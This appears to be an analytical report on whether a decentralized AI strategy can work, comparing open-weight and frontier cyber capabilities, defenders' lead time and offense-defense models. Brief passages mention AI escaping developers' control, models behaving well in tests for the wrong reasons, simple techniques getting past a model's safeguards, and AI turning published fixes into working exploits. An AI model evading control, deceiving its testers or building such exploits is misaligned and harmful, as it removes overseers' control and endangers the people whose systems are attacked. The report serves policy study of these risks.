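# Tensions among the preconditions for a decentralized AI strategy

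## What is a decentralized AI strategy, and what must be true for it to work?

A decentralized AI strategy is a plan for getting through the arrival of very capable AI by spreading that capability among many actors and building good defenses, rather than relying on a single actor to keep everyone safe. AI systems may soon outperform human experts at most mental work. Such systems could help a small group build a pandemic virus, escape their developers' control, or give their owners more power than any government has held. Most proposals for handling these risks put somebody in charge. A decentralized strategy instead aims to limit the damage that any one bad actor, human or AI, can do.

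On the usual account, the strategy has four requirements. AI must go from roughly human-level to far beyond it slowly enough for institutions to respond (slow takeoff). Many others must soon be able to do what the leading developers can do (fast diffusion). Ordinary developers must be able to make powerful AI reliably do what they intend, at modest cost (easy alignment). Protective measures must be in place before the attacks they are meant to stop become widely possible (defense keeping pace). None of these is absurd, but the strategy needs all four at once, and it isn't obvious that they are compatible.

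### The two main rivals

One alternative is to back a single leading project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a version of this in which the US government races to build advanced AI, then uses it to take control of AI development everywhere. The paper comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to escape human control by default. For this plan to work, the project must stay ahead of other countries without provoking a war, keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and keep control of its own AI. It must also turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to dominate all others, without becoming a tyranny.

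The other alternative is a global halt, which the MIRI team prefers. Governments would first build what the team calls an "off switch", the legal and technical systems for finding and restricting dangerous AI work. They would then stop the development of frontier models, the most capable in existence, until researchers had good grounds for thinking it safe to resume, which could take decades.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also discusses the decentralized route briefly, and is pessimistic about it because some technologies look much easier to weaponize than to defend against, as with biological weapons.

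### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the blockchain platform Ethereum, set out the best-known version of the strategy in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He named it "d/acc", a play on "e/acc" (effective accelerationism), a movement that wants faster technological progress in nearly every area. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. Buterin shares much of the accelerationists' enthusiasm but wants people to choose which technologies they speed up. He was also responding to plans to save the world by giving a small group enormous power and hoping they use it well. In each of nine small online polls he ran, a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade for everyone over letting one body monopolize it. His followers are not a random sample of the public, but the result held across three platforms and three kinds of monopolist.

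The program ties decentralization to defense on the view that a decentralized world needs good defenses to stay decentralized. Switzerland, for example, can leave great power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Buterin (2025) generalized this example in *d/acc*, arguing that decentralized political systems do well where defense is easy. Where defense is hard, he argued, the more likely result is a war of all against all, followed by rule of the strongest.

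The program covers four kinds of defense. Physical defense means sturdier infrastructure that keeps people alive when supply chains break. Biological defense includes air filtering, germ-killing ultraviolet light, wastewater monitoring and vaccines that local facilities can make within weeks. Cyber defense means computers that are hard to break into. "Info defense" deals with problems like misinformation, where reasonable people disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin's favorite example is Community Notes, the system on Twitter that shows corrections when users on both sides of the political divide approve them.

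Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, gave rough numbers for the biological part. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, and one of its branches ends with an AI using engineered diseases to kill nearly everyone. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the story gains godlike powers while everybody else's defenses stay about where they are today. He guesses that better air could cut transmission of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warning of infection threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, within the 10-to-20-fold range he gives. He thinks this would stop even measles from spreading. That looks optimistic at the lower end of the range, because the usual textbook figure for measles is 12 to 18 new infections per case where nobody is immune, so a tenfold cut would leave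 each case infecting more than one other person.

Buterin lists the preconditions for these defenses. Local authorities that the hostile AI does not control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once. It also must not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. All of these come close to requiring that no actor be too far ahead, and Buterin himself concludes that defense is unrealistic in exactly those worlds where one actor is far ahead of everyone else, which is the case for diffusion.

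Buterin thinks superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) would be safer in ten years than in three, and safer still in thirty, so the program is not a call to build frontier AI faster. The January 2025 essay adds emergency measures for slowing AI down, but Buterin treats them as stopgaps because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop about five years later.

Buterin also questions whether a world of many AIs would stay balanced. The share of the Ethereum network running the dominant program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%, but this took a deliberate, coordinated effort to avoid depending on any one piece of software; market forces alone did not bring it about. He fears that if AIs can improve themselves, the strongest could pull ahead quickly and nothing would restore the balance.

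### Cooperative Development

A second version, called Cooperative Development, comes from AI governance research, where analysts have compared it with a single national project and a global moratorium. National and international rules give trustworthy developers a head start, which they use to build AI they can rely on. They then apply that AI to defensive work, including securing software, watching for new pathogens, checking other AI systems, and advising officials. Society adopts these protections before less careful developers catch up.

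The plan assumes that dangerous capabilities will probably spread eventually, and aims to extend responsible developers' lead over irresponsible ones. Proposals differ on how much government involvement this requires. In some versions, liability law and incentives might be enough, while others involve "soft nationalization", in which a few favored companies work closely with the state. Humans keep the central decisions for as long as possible, because rivals who each hand decisions to their AIs could start a race that nobody can stop.

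The analysts who laid out the plan were frank about what would sink it:

- Offense far outruns defense. Since the capabilities reach many actors eventually, the plan has no answer to this.
- One actor breaks the agreements and races ahead before enforcement or defenses are ready.
- Competition among many developers wears down safety standards, even though no one of them intends it.
- Alignment proves too hard for regulators and public-private partnerships to enforce.
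- China or another power does not deal in good faith, so the cooperating countries give up their lead for nothing.

Offense and alignment are already among the four conditions. The other three items are about rivalry, which produces race pressure, the incentive to cut safety work for fear that someone else will get ahead. Much of the tension among the four conditions involves race pressure.

The two versions also have a basic disagreement about whether a long lead is desirable. Cooperative Development calls for careful developers to be well ahead, while Buterin sees a long lead as the danger. A lead long enough to build defenses but too short to dominate anyone might satisfy both, but neither version specifies how long that is.

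### The four conditions, made testable

The conditions are usually stated too vaguely to be proven false. The thresholds below are stipulations, and others could be reasonable, as long as both sides of an argument use the same ones.

The **slow takeoff** condition holds if at least three years pass between two milestones. The first is when AI can do essentially any job that a human expert can do from a computer. The second is when AI is far better than the best humans at everything that confers power, such as research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. Three years is roughly enough time for a legislature to notice a problem, pass a law and see it take effect.

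If only this condition fails, the leader may get too far ahead for rivals to catch up. In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that when every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay fixed, so a 10% lead remains a 10% lead. When growth is faster than exponential, the leader's percentage lead grows. A sudden jump could let whoever finds it first take everything. Fast diffusion is little help in these cases, because if rivals get copies after six months and the whole takeoff lasts six months, the copies arrive after the contest is over.

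Takeoff speed is different from timelines, which concern how soon powerful AI arrives. AI could reach human level in two years and take another decade to go far beyond it, or it could reach human level in thirty years and go far beyond it within a month. The difference matters for the objection to d/acc that Buterin found most compelling. Critics in AI safety told him that human-level AI might be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. That is a slow takeoff by the test above, but it leaves only six years to rebuild the world's defenses, and the same critics thought the program could use something like half a century.

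**Fast diffusion** holds if, within about a year of one developer reaching a capability, a good number of independent actors in several countries can use something equivalent, and the original developer cannot cut off their access. If it fails while the other preconditions hold, the world ends up with a single leading project (or two or three) by default, without anyone having chosen that outcome or designed safeguards for it. Everyone else's safety then depends on the leader's goodwill, because even a perfectly obedient AI would be obeying the leader.

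**Easy alignment.** A developer outside the top few, using published methods and perhaps a tenth of its budget, can produce a powerful model that keeps doing what the developer intends, even under pressure and even when it could get away with something else. The last part is hard to check because a model may behave well in tests for the wrong reasons. Of the four conditions, people are most likely to misjudge this one in advance.

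Hard alignment is especially dangerous in a decentralized world because many developers could each fail at it. Suppose each developer independently has a 1% chance of releasing a dangerously misaligned system. The chance of at least one such release is then about 5% with five developers and about 63% with a hundred. Real developers copy each other's methods, so their failures would not be independent, and good defenses might contain a single bad release. Defenders would also have to rely on tools they could not trust. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that securing infrastructure and guarding against rogue agents in real time will require AI that is both powerful and aligned (quoted in Willison 2026).

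**Defense must keep pace with attack.** For every kind of attack that could do catastrophic damage, such as an engineered pandemic or a lasting shutdown of the power grid, enough protection must be in place before the attack becomes widely possible. The condition fails if protection comes too late for even one kind of attack.

This is stricter than requiring a favorable offense-defense balance, which means that preventing harm is easier than causing it when both sides have the same technology. Even with a favorable balance, defenses can arrive late. Buterin expects the balance in cybersecurity to eventually favor defense strongly, because software makers will run AI bug-finders on their code before they release it. But he grants that in the short run, an attacker who alone has such a tool will find lots of bugs.

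Easy alignment does not protect against misuse, since a well-aligned AI may serve a terrorist as faithfully as a hospital. In a world that favors offense, Buterin expects a constant risk of either catastrophe or someone stepping in as protector and keeping power permanently, and either outcome would end decentralization.

### Three meanings of diffusion

A good deal of confusion comes from the word "diffusion", which people use for processes that move at very different speeds.

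One is the spread of model weights and know-how. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without permission and try to remove its safeguards. Copies spread when a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, or when someone steals the weights of a closed model. Know-how spreads through papers and staff who change jobs, and nobody can recall it or the copied weights afterward.

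People can also get access through paid services, where the provider keeps the model on its own machines and sells the use of it. Millions of people may have access on launch day, but the provider can watch what they do and cut them off. Control can stay tight even when access is universal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal in which the United States and China confine training and hosting to data centers that both can inspect, raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate, and make the resulting AIs available to everyone in the world. By the test above, this would not count as fast diffusion, because the people running the data centers could still cut off everyone else's access.

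Adoption, by contrast, happens when a water utility or a health ministry changes how it works. Even Buterin, an optimist about all this, says that large parts of government still run on pen and paper.

Different parts of the strategy depend on different kinds of diffusion. A balance of power requires weights and know-how to spread, because customers who can lose their accounts overnight have little power to act as a counterweight. Attackers also gain most from weights, since nobody monitors how they use them. Defense mostly depends on adoption, because many defenses protect people only once most of society uses them, whereas a single attacker needs only a working tool. Weights could spread in months while adoption takes years, so fast open-weight releases don't show that defenders will benefit quickly.

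### How the conditions might interact

Two conditions support each other if the truth of one makes the other more likely, and undermine each other if it makes the other less likely. Scenario writers often set these relationships aside. For example, *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, treats the speed of progress and the concentration of development as separate variables. This helps show what a fast and decentralized world would look like, but leaves open how likely that world is. The four conditions form six pairs, whose suspected relationships are described below.

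| Pair | Suspected direction | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff and fast diffusion | Mixed | Followers get time to catch up, but incumbents get time to dig in, and close rivals may race and shorten the takeoff |
| Slow takeoff and easy alignment | Mostly support | Developers can find and fix failures between generations, though easy alignment also removes a reason to go slowly |
| Slow takeoff and defense keeping pace | Support | Defenders get more time to build and install protections |
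| Fast diffusion and easy alignment | Mostly undermine | Close rivals have less time for safety work, and more developers have to get it right |
| Fast diffusion and defense keeping pace | Mixed, leaning toward undermine | Attackers get the tools sooner; defenders do too, but adopt them slowly |
| Easy alignment and defense keeping pace | Mixed | Defenders can trust their AI, and so can attackers |

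A table of pairs leaves out longer chains of effects. If fast diffusion makes developers race, and racing shortens the takeoff, defenders lose time for two reasons. Attackers get each capability sooner, and the next capability is developed sooner.

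## Does fast diffusion leave defenders enough time?

At the speeds researchers measured in 2026, fast diffusion leaves enough time for defenses that take a few months to put in place, but probably too little for those that take much more than a year. This way of counting time comes from Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models.

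Toner accepts that the threat is real but thinks permanent restriction would fail, because it has to limit access to a fixed level of capability. The best model gets more expensive to train over time, so only a few developers can build it and a government can keep track of them. But once somebody has reached a given level, the cost of matching it drops quickly, so a government that wants to stop novices from getting AI help with hacking the power grid would have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

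*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the falling cost with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Training it took at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

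If a dangerous capability is going to spread anyway, defenders can still use the time before it does to prepare. Toner calls this time the adaptation buffer, which runs from when there is a clear forecast that the capability is coming to when it is widely available. During that period, governments and companies can help utilities rework their security, build new AI tools into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment.

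### The buffer as an inequality

The argument comes down to a comparison of three lengths of time:

*W* + *L* ≥ *D*

*W* is the warning time, from a clear forecast of a capability to the first frontier model that has it. *L* is the lag from that model to wide availability. *D* is how long it takes to get defenses in place. If *W* + *L* is less than *D*, attackers get the capability while people are still exposed.

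Faster diffusion shortens the lag, *L*, and each month cut from the lag shortens the buffer by a month. Faster copying doesn't make forecasts arrive earlier to compensate. This report's threshold for fast diffusion, a lag of about a year, therefore caps the buffer. Even at the slowest diffusion that still counts as fast, a defense that takes three years needs at least two years of warning.

The inequality makes two assumptions that favor defenders. The first is that they start work on the day of the forecast, but many will wait until somebody demonstrates the danger. The second is that they can start without the AI itself. They can stockpile masks without it, but they can't use a model to search software for flaws until that model exists, so that kind of work has to fit inside *L* alone.

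The lag can also end before an open-weight model catches up, if the closed model's safeguards fail or someone steals its weights. Bernardi and colleagues point out that users can get around many safeguards, and that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta began giving researchers access on request.

*D* varies by defense, since some defenses are much quicker to arrange than others. Bernardi and colleagues sort society's adaptations into three kinds: making harmful use harder or costlier, stopping it from doing initial harm, and limiting the damage afterward. Against attacks on infrastructure, these could include better intrusion detection, AI-assisted cyber defense, and backup systems with rapid repair plans. A utility that can't replace its control software in time might still be able to keep spare equipment and practice running by hand, which could reduce a catastrophe to a short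 disruption.

### How long is the lag?

The most detailed public measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones covers hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that need a decade's experience. AISI then looked for earlier closed models with similar success rates and counted the months between release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released that February.

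AISI also ran the models against simulated company networks. One requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan.

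CAISI, the US government's testing center, reached similar results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which also compared general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured the lag with an index combining many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) looks only at hacking and covers Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3.

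| Source | Capability | Open-weight models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
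| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Best available, 2023 to 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available, early 2026 | 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Some of the spread comes from different definitions of catching up. Epoch AI uses a lenient rule that counts an open-weight model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. Requiring the open model's best-estimate score to be higher lengthens the lag from four months to six. As another check, the open models were on average 8 points behind on the index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, which puts them about seven months behind.

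The tests differ too. AISI's tasks cover several branches of hacking, while Epoch AI's cyber index draws on about fifteen benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, these mostly measure how well a model can build a working attack from a known flaw. Frontier capabilities also jumped in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared. AISI warned that its July figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. The longer lag in October would be expected if they hadn't fully repeated it.

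It's hard to see a trend in these findings. AISI found the gap narrowing and Epoch AI found it widening slightly, but they used different tests over different periods.

### Is the true lag longer?

Fast diffusion probably leaves defenders enough time, because biases in the data tend to make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. These models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and Epoch AI suspects that their developers tune them harder to the public ones. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 scored 42% on an unpublished CAISI software test, while Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

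The other bias is that these studies can only count publicly known models. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The published lag would be four months, even though the open-weight model came seven months after the company finished its own.

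Those extra three months help defenders only if the company tells them what model it has or lets them use it. Hidden models hurt the rest of the decentralized strategy, because they make the leaders' real lead over everyone else longer than the published lags.

Attackers could also close the gap faster than the table implies. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, and a determined attacker might. The open models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, one full run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but at that price an attacker can afford dozens of attempts.

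### What six months of warning would buy

With an illustrative warning time of six months, AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months would give defenders a buffer of 10 to 13 months. A defense that takes 6 months to deploy would be ready with 4 to 7 months to spare. One that takes 18 months would be 5 to 8 months late, and attackers could act without facing it in the meantime. It would still have been late with the longer lags of 2025, because a lag of 6 to 10 months gives a buffer of only 12 to 16 months.

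How much warning defenders can realistically expect depends largely on how fast the frontier is moving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates how long a hacking task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. Other groups get similar numbers. Data from the nonprofit METR imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general, and the safety research firm Lyptus Research found 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

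Shorter doubling times reduce warning time. Suppose models can handle one-hour tasks today and become dangerous when they can handle eight-hour tasks, which is three doublings away. If each doubling takes 8 months, a forecaster who sees the trend has two years' notice, but if each takes 4.7 months, the notice falls to about 14 months. Defenders lose ten months of warning even if capabilities spread no faster than before. A slower takeoff would restore some of that time.

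Capabilities can also arrive sooner than a trend predicts. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded what both of AISI's doubling rates predicted, so anyone who had planned around the February trend would have expected their capabilities later. AISI can't yet tell whether the two models are a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Its test can hardly measure them, because they succeed at nearly all of its longest tasks, and only six of those take eight hours or more.

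The same pace creates a problem for slow projects that do get finished. If the length of tasks models can handle kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would be about 14 times as long at the end of an 18-month project as at the start. A defense built to stop the attacks possible at the start might be badly out of date by the time it was installed.

In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner considered this forecast clear enough to conclude that the buffer for biological weapons had already begun. None of the studies in the table measures the lag in biology, so they don't make clear how much of the buffer is left. AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other fields.

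### How fast do defenders move?

Events in 2026 tested this idea. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and described it as the first model that could build sophisticated hacking tools from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected others to catch up, so it gave access mainly to trusted defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

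Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that attackers now had access to similarly capable models. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, so they have an interest in that conclusion. But outside testers also rate the model highly. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open-weight model, though it still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Defenders had about four months before GLM-5.3 came out, and perhaps somewhat longer before an openly available model fully matched Mythos Preview.

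Some defenders had plenty of time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reports in *The zero-days are numbered* that it tried an early version of Mythos Preview on its code and shipped fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in a single release. Mozilla controls its own code and can send updates straight to users, and its engineers had been working on the problem around the clock.

Most organizations are slower. In 2025 the median company took 43 days to patch a critical bug, up from 32 days the year before, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). Some of the delay is justified, because security teams often have to test that a patch won't crash anything, and many fixes require taking systems offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

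The software maker also needs time to write the patch. Researchers who find a serious flaw customarily give the vendor up to 90 days to ship a fix before they go public (The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*). If a vendor uses all 90 days and a customer then takes the median 43 days, the total is 133 days, or a little over four months. Even if a defender finds a flaw on the first day of the lag, the fix could reach the typical company just after a four-month lag ends. A seven-month lag would leave more than two months to spare. This calculation is rough, since many vendors take less than 90 days and half of companies take more than 43.

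Patching is also one of the quicker defenses; Covid vaccines took longer. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first Western regulators authorized vaccines that December. That took eleven months even in an emergency with enormous budgets, and most people still hadn't received a dose. The 18 months in the example above are a guess, but a plausible one for work that involves factories, or thousands of small utilities with few security staff.

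In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, draws a different conclusion. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and he argues that defenses which stop one attack can then stop millions.

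Delangue has a point that the inequality doesn't capture, which is that the lag also delays some defenders. A hospital outside a program like Glasswing can't use the restricted model during those months, and faster diffusion would give it the tool sooner. But the ransomware gang would get the tool on the same day, and the hospital would still have to test its patches. Early access helps most when the people who get it can protect everyone else, as Mozilla can. Whether defenders come out ahead once both sides have the same tools depends on the offense-defense balance.

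### When the fix gives away the flaw

Fixing flaws during the buffer creates a new danger, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry tested this with GLM-5.3 in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026). The model turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after the team had spent more than $100,000 on setup and experiments. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, despite comparable spending. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a separate flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed.

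For flaws like these, the time that matters is now the gap between publishing a fix and installing it on people's computers. Firefox and Chrome both ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues had working attacks in under two days. They recommend keeping fixes private until the updates are ready to ship. That helps browser makers, whose software largely updates itself, but it does less for a company that needs 43 days to install a patch after it arrives. Axios reports that one attacker built a working attack and aimed it at government customers within nine hours of a critical flaw becoming public.

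Thousands of newly discovered flaws therefore require thousands of fixes, and each published fix could help attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it yet. Finding the flaws is still worthwhile, because they already existed and attackers with good AI could have found them on their own. But giving the people who find flaws a head start helps much less if the people who install fixes don't also speed up.

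### Where Toner thinks the approach could fail

Toner does not promise that adaptation will work, and she is pessimistic about our chances if AI advances very quickly. Society could then face several new kinds of misuse within a few years, on top of economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and the possible loss of control over superintelligent systems. The inequality treats each threat separately, but defenses against all of them depend on the same engineers, officials and budgets. Two defenses that would each take six months could take a year if the same team has to build both.

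She also worries that somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would then be no lag, because everyone would already have the weights. AISI's results make this easy to imagine. On its simulated networks, recent models gain the most from processing more text, and AISI thinks they would probably do even better if they could process more than the most it allowed. A later version of Mythos Preview also solved a network that the earlier one had not.

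To lengthen the buffer, Toner supports better forecasting and limited efforts to delay the spread of particular capabilities, including the existing practice of keeping frontier models private for a while. Such delays conflict with the fast-diffusion condition, even if they slow diffusion by only months, but the measurements suggest that defenders would benefit from the extra time.

Her argument is about people misusing AI, and she is much less confident that it holds for an AI that escapes human control. A hostile AI at the frontier wouldn't have to wait for its capabilities to spread, so *L* is zero for that threat and defenders have only whatever warning they got.

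## When everyone has powerful AI, does defense or offense gain more?

If attackers and defenders get the same AI on the same day, attackers will probably gain more at first in cybersecurity, but defenders can eventually come out ahead if they put in enough effort. In biology, attackers will probably gain more unless societies have already installed protections that work no matter whose AI is better. Because defenders get no head start in this scenario, the outcome depends on the offense-defense balance itself.

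People measure the balance between offense and defense in several ways, including how much each side has to spend, how much damage attacks do, and how tempting it is to attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews these measures and concludes that which side is ahead matters less than whether technology and policy push the balance toward defense. That is sensible advice for a government, but anyone who wants to spread powerful AI widely still needs to know which side is ahead, because attackers will get the AI too.

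### When both sides search for the same flaws

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more and the ratio between their investments stays the same. They found that in some kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

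One of their cases is the search for "zero days", software flaws that attackers know about and the software's developers and users don't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find *A* of them, and the defender finds and fixes *D*. Each side finds its flaws at random. The average number of zero days the attacker ends up with is

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

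min(*N*, *A*) is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest of the formula is the share of flaws the defender missed. The table shows the result for a program with ten flaws when both sides put in equal effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe work with averages, and the last column follows from the same assumptions.

| Flaws each side finds | Attacker's zero days, on average | Chance the attacker has at least one |
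|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When both sides find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. As both find more, the defender will already have fixed most of the flaws the attacker finds. Better AI tools act like extra effort on both sides, so in this model they help attackers until the defender finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that.

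In the last column, however, a defender who finds nine flaws out of ten still faces a 90% chance that the attacker knows about the tenth. If one flaw is enough to shut down a power grid, defenders gain little safety until they have found almost all of the flaws.

Some of the model's assumptions are too unfavorable to defense. Two people searching with the same AI would probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favors the defender. If both sides found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would have no zero days. Fast diffusion could increase the overlap by giving everyone the same few models.

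Other assumptions are too optimistic. In the model, no new flaws appear during the search, but programmers add code all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to win decisively only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. The model also assumes a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it, but companies often take weeks to install a fix.

Defenders also have to make the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing. If *D* is zero, the attacker can use every flaw it finds, so a tool that helps it find twice as many flaws gives it twice as many zero days. The same AI could therefore make Firefox safer and a small water utility more exposed.

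### When extra effort never favors defense

According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, this pattern occurs if fully covering any one line of attack stops attacks along it, enough investment lets the defender cover every line, and attackers can exploit the gaps until then.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. On average, the ship takes one hit from 10 missiles and 100 hits from 1,000, so it takes more hits as both sides spend more. The ship also can't put up a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

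So for any weapon, a lot depends on whether defenders could ever cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

### One weapon without a defense

The most serious objection to decentralization is that a single gap in defenses could defeat it. If one technology is cheap, can kill on an enormous scale, and has no workable defense, an attacker could use it no matter how well defenders protect against everything else.

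Critics who argue this way conclude that a central authority must get the most powerful AI first and remove dangerous capabilities from any AI it lets others use. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's 2025 proposal to keep dangerous AI from terrorists is a less drastic response to a similar worry.

The logic is sound, so the argument depends on whether such a weapon is possible and how many people could build it. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that life uses. In 2024 a group of scientists warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to stop them. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and the scientists thought they were at least a decade away, though better AI could shorten that time.

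There may also be candidates that nobody has thought of. If ten future technologies each had an independent 5% chance of being cheap, catastrophic and impossible to defend against, the chance that at least one would be all three is about 40%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a critic doesn't need to be confident about any particular weapon.

The number of people who could build the weapon matters as much as whether it exists. There is no reliable defense against a large nuclear attack, yet the world has avoided nuclear war since 1945, with only a handful of states holding the weapons. Suppose instead that 10,000 groups could each cause a catastrophe, and that each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The total risk would be about 1% a year, or 26% over thirty years. With 100,000 groups, it would be nearly 10% a year. Fast diffusion strengthens the objection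 by increasing the number of groups.

The resources needed for layered defenses don't seem to grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply. Some critics argue that defense requires such growth, while attackers' needs grow only in proportion. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get past several defenses before anyone detects them. In a simple version, an attacker is as likely to be detected at each layer as to get past it, so the chance of getting through ten layers is about one in 1,000. Adding one more layer halves that chance, which offsets a doubling in the number of attacks.

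Speed is a bigger problem. If AI doubles the attacker's speed and the defender's speed doesn't change, the attacker wins two races out of three, and its chance of getting through ten layers rises to about 1 in 58. The defender would need about 17 layers to bring that chance back down to its original level. But defenders can slow attackers down, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting how fast data can leave, or locking accounts. Attackers also often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

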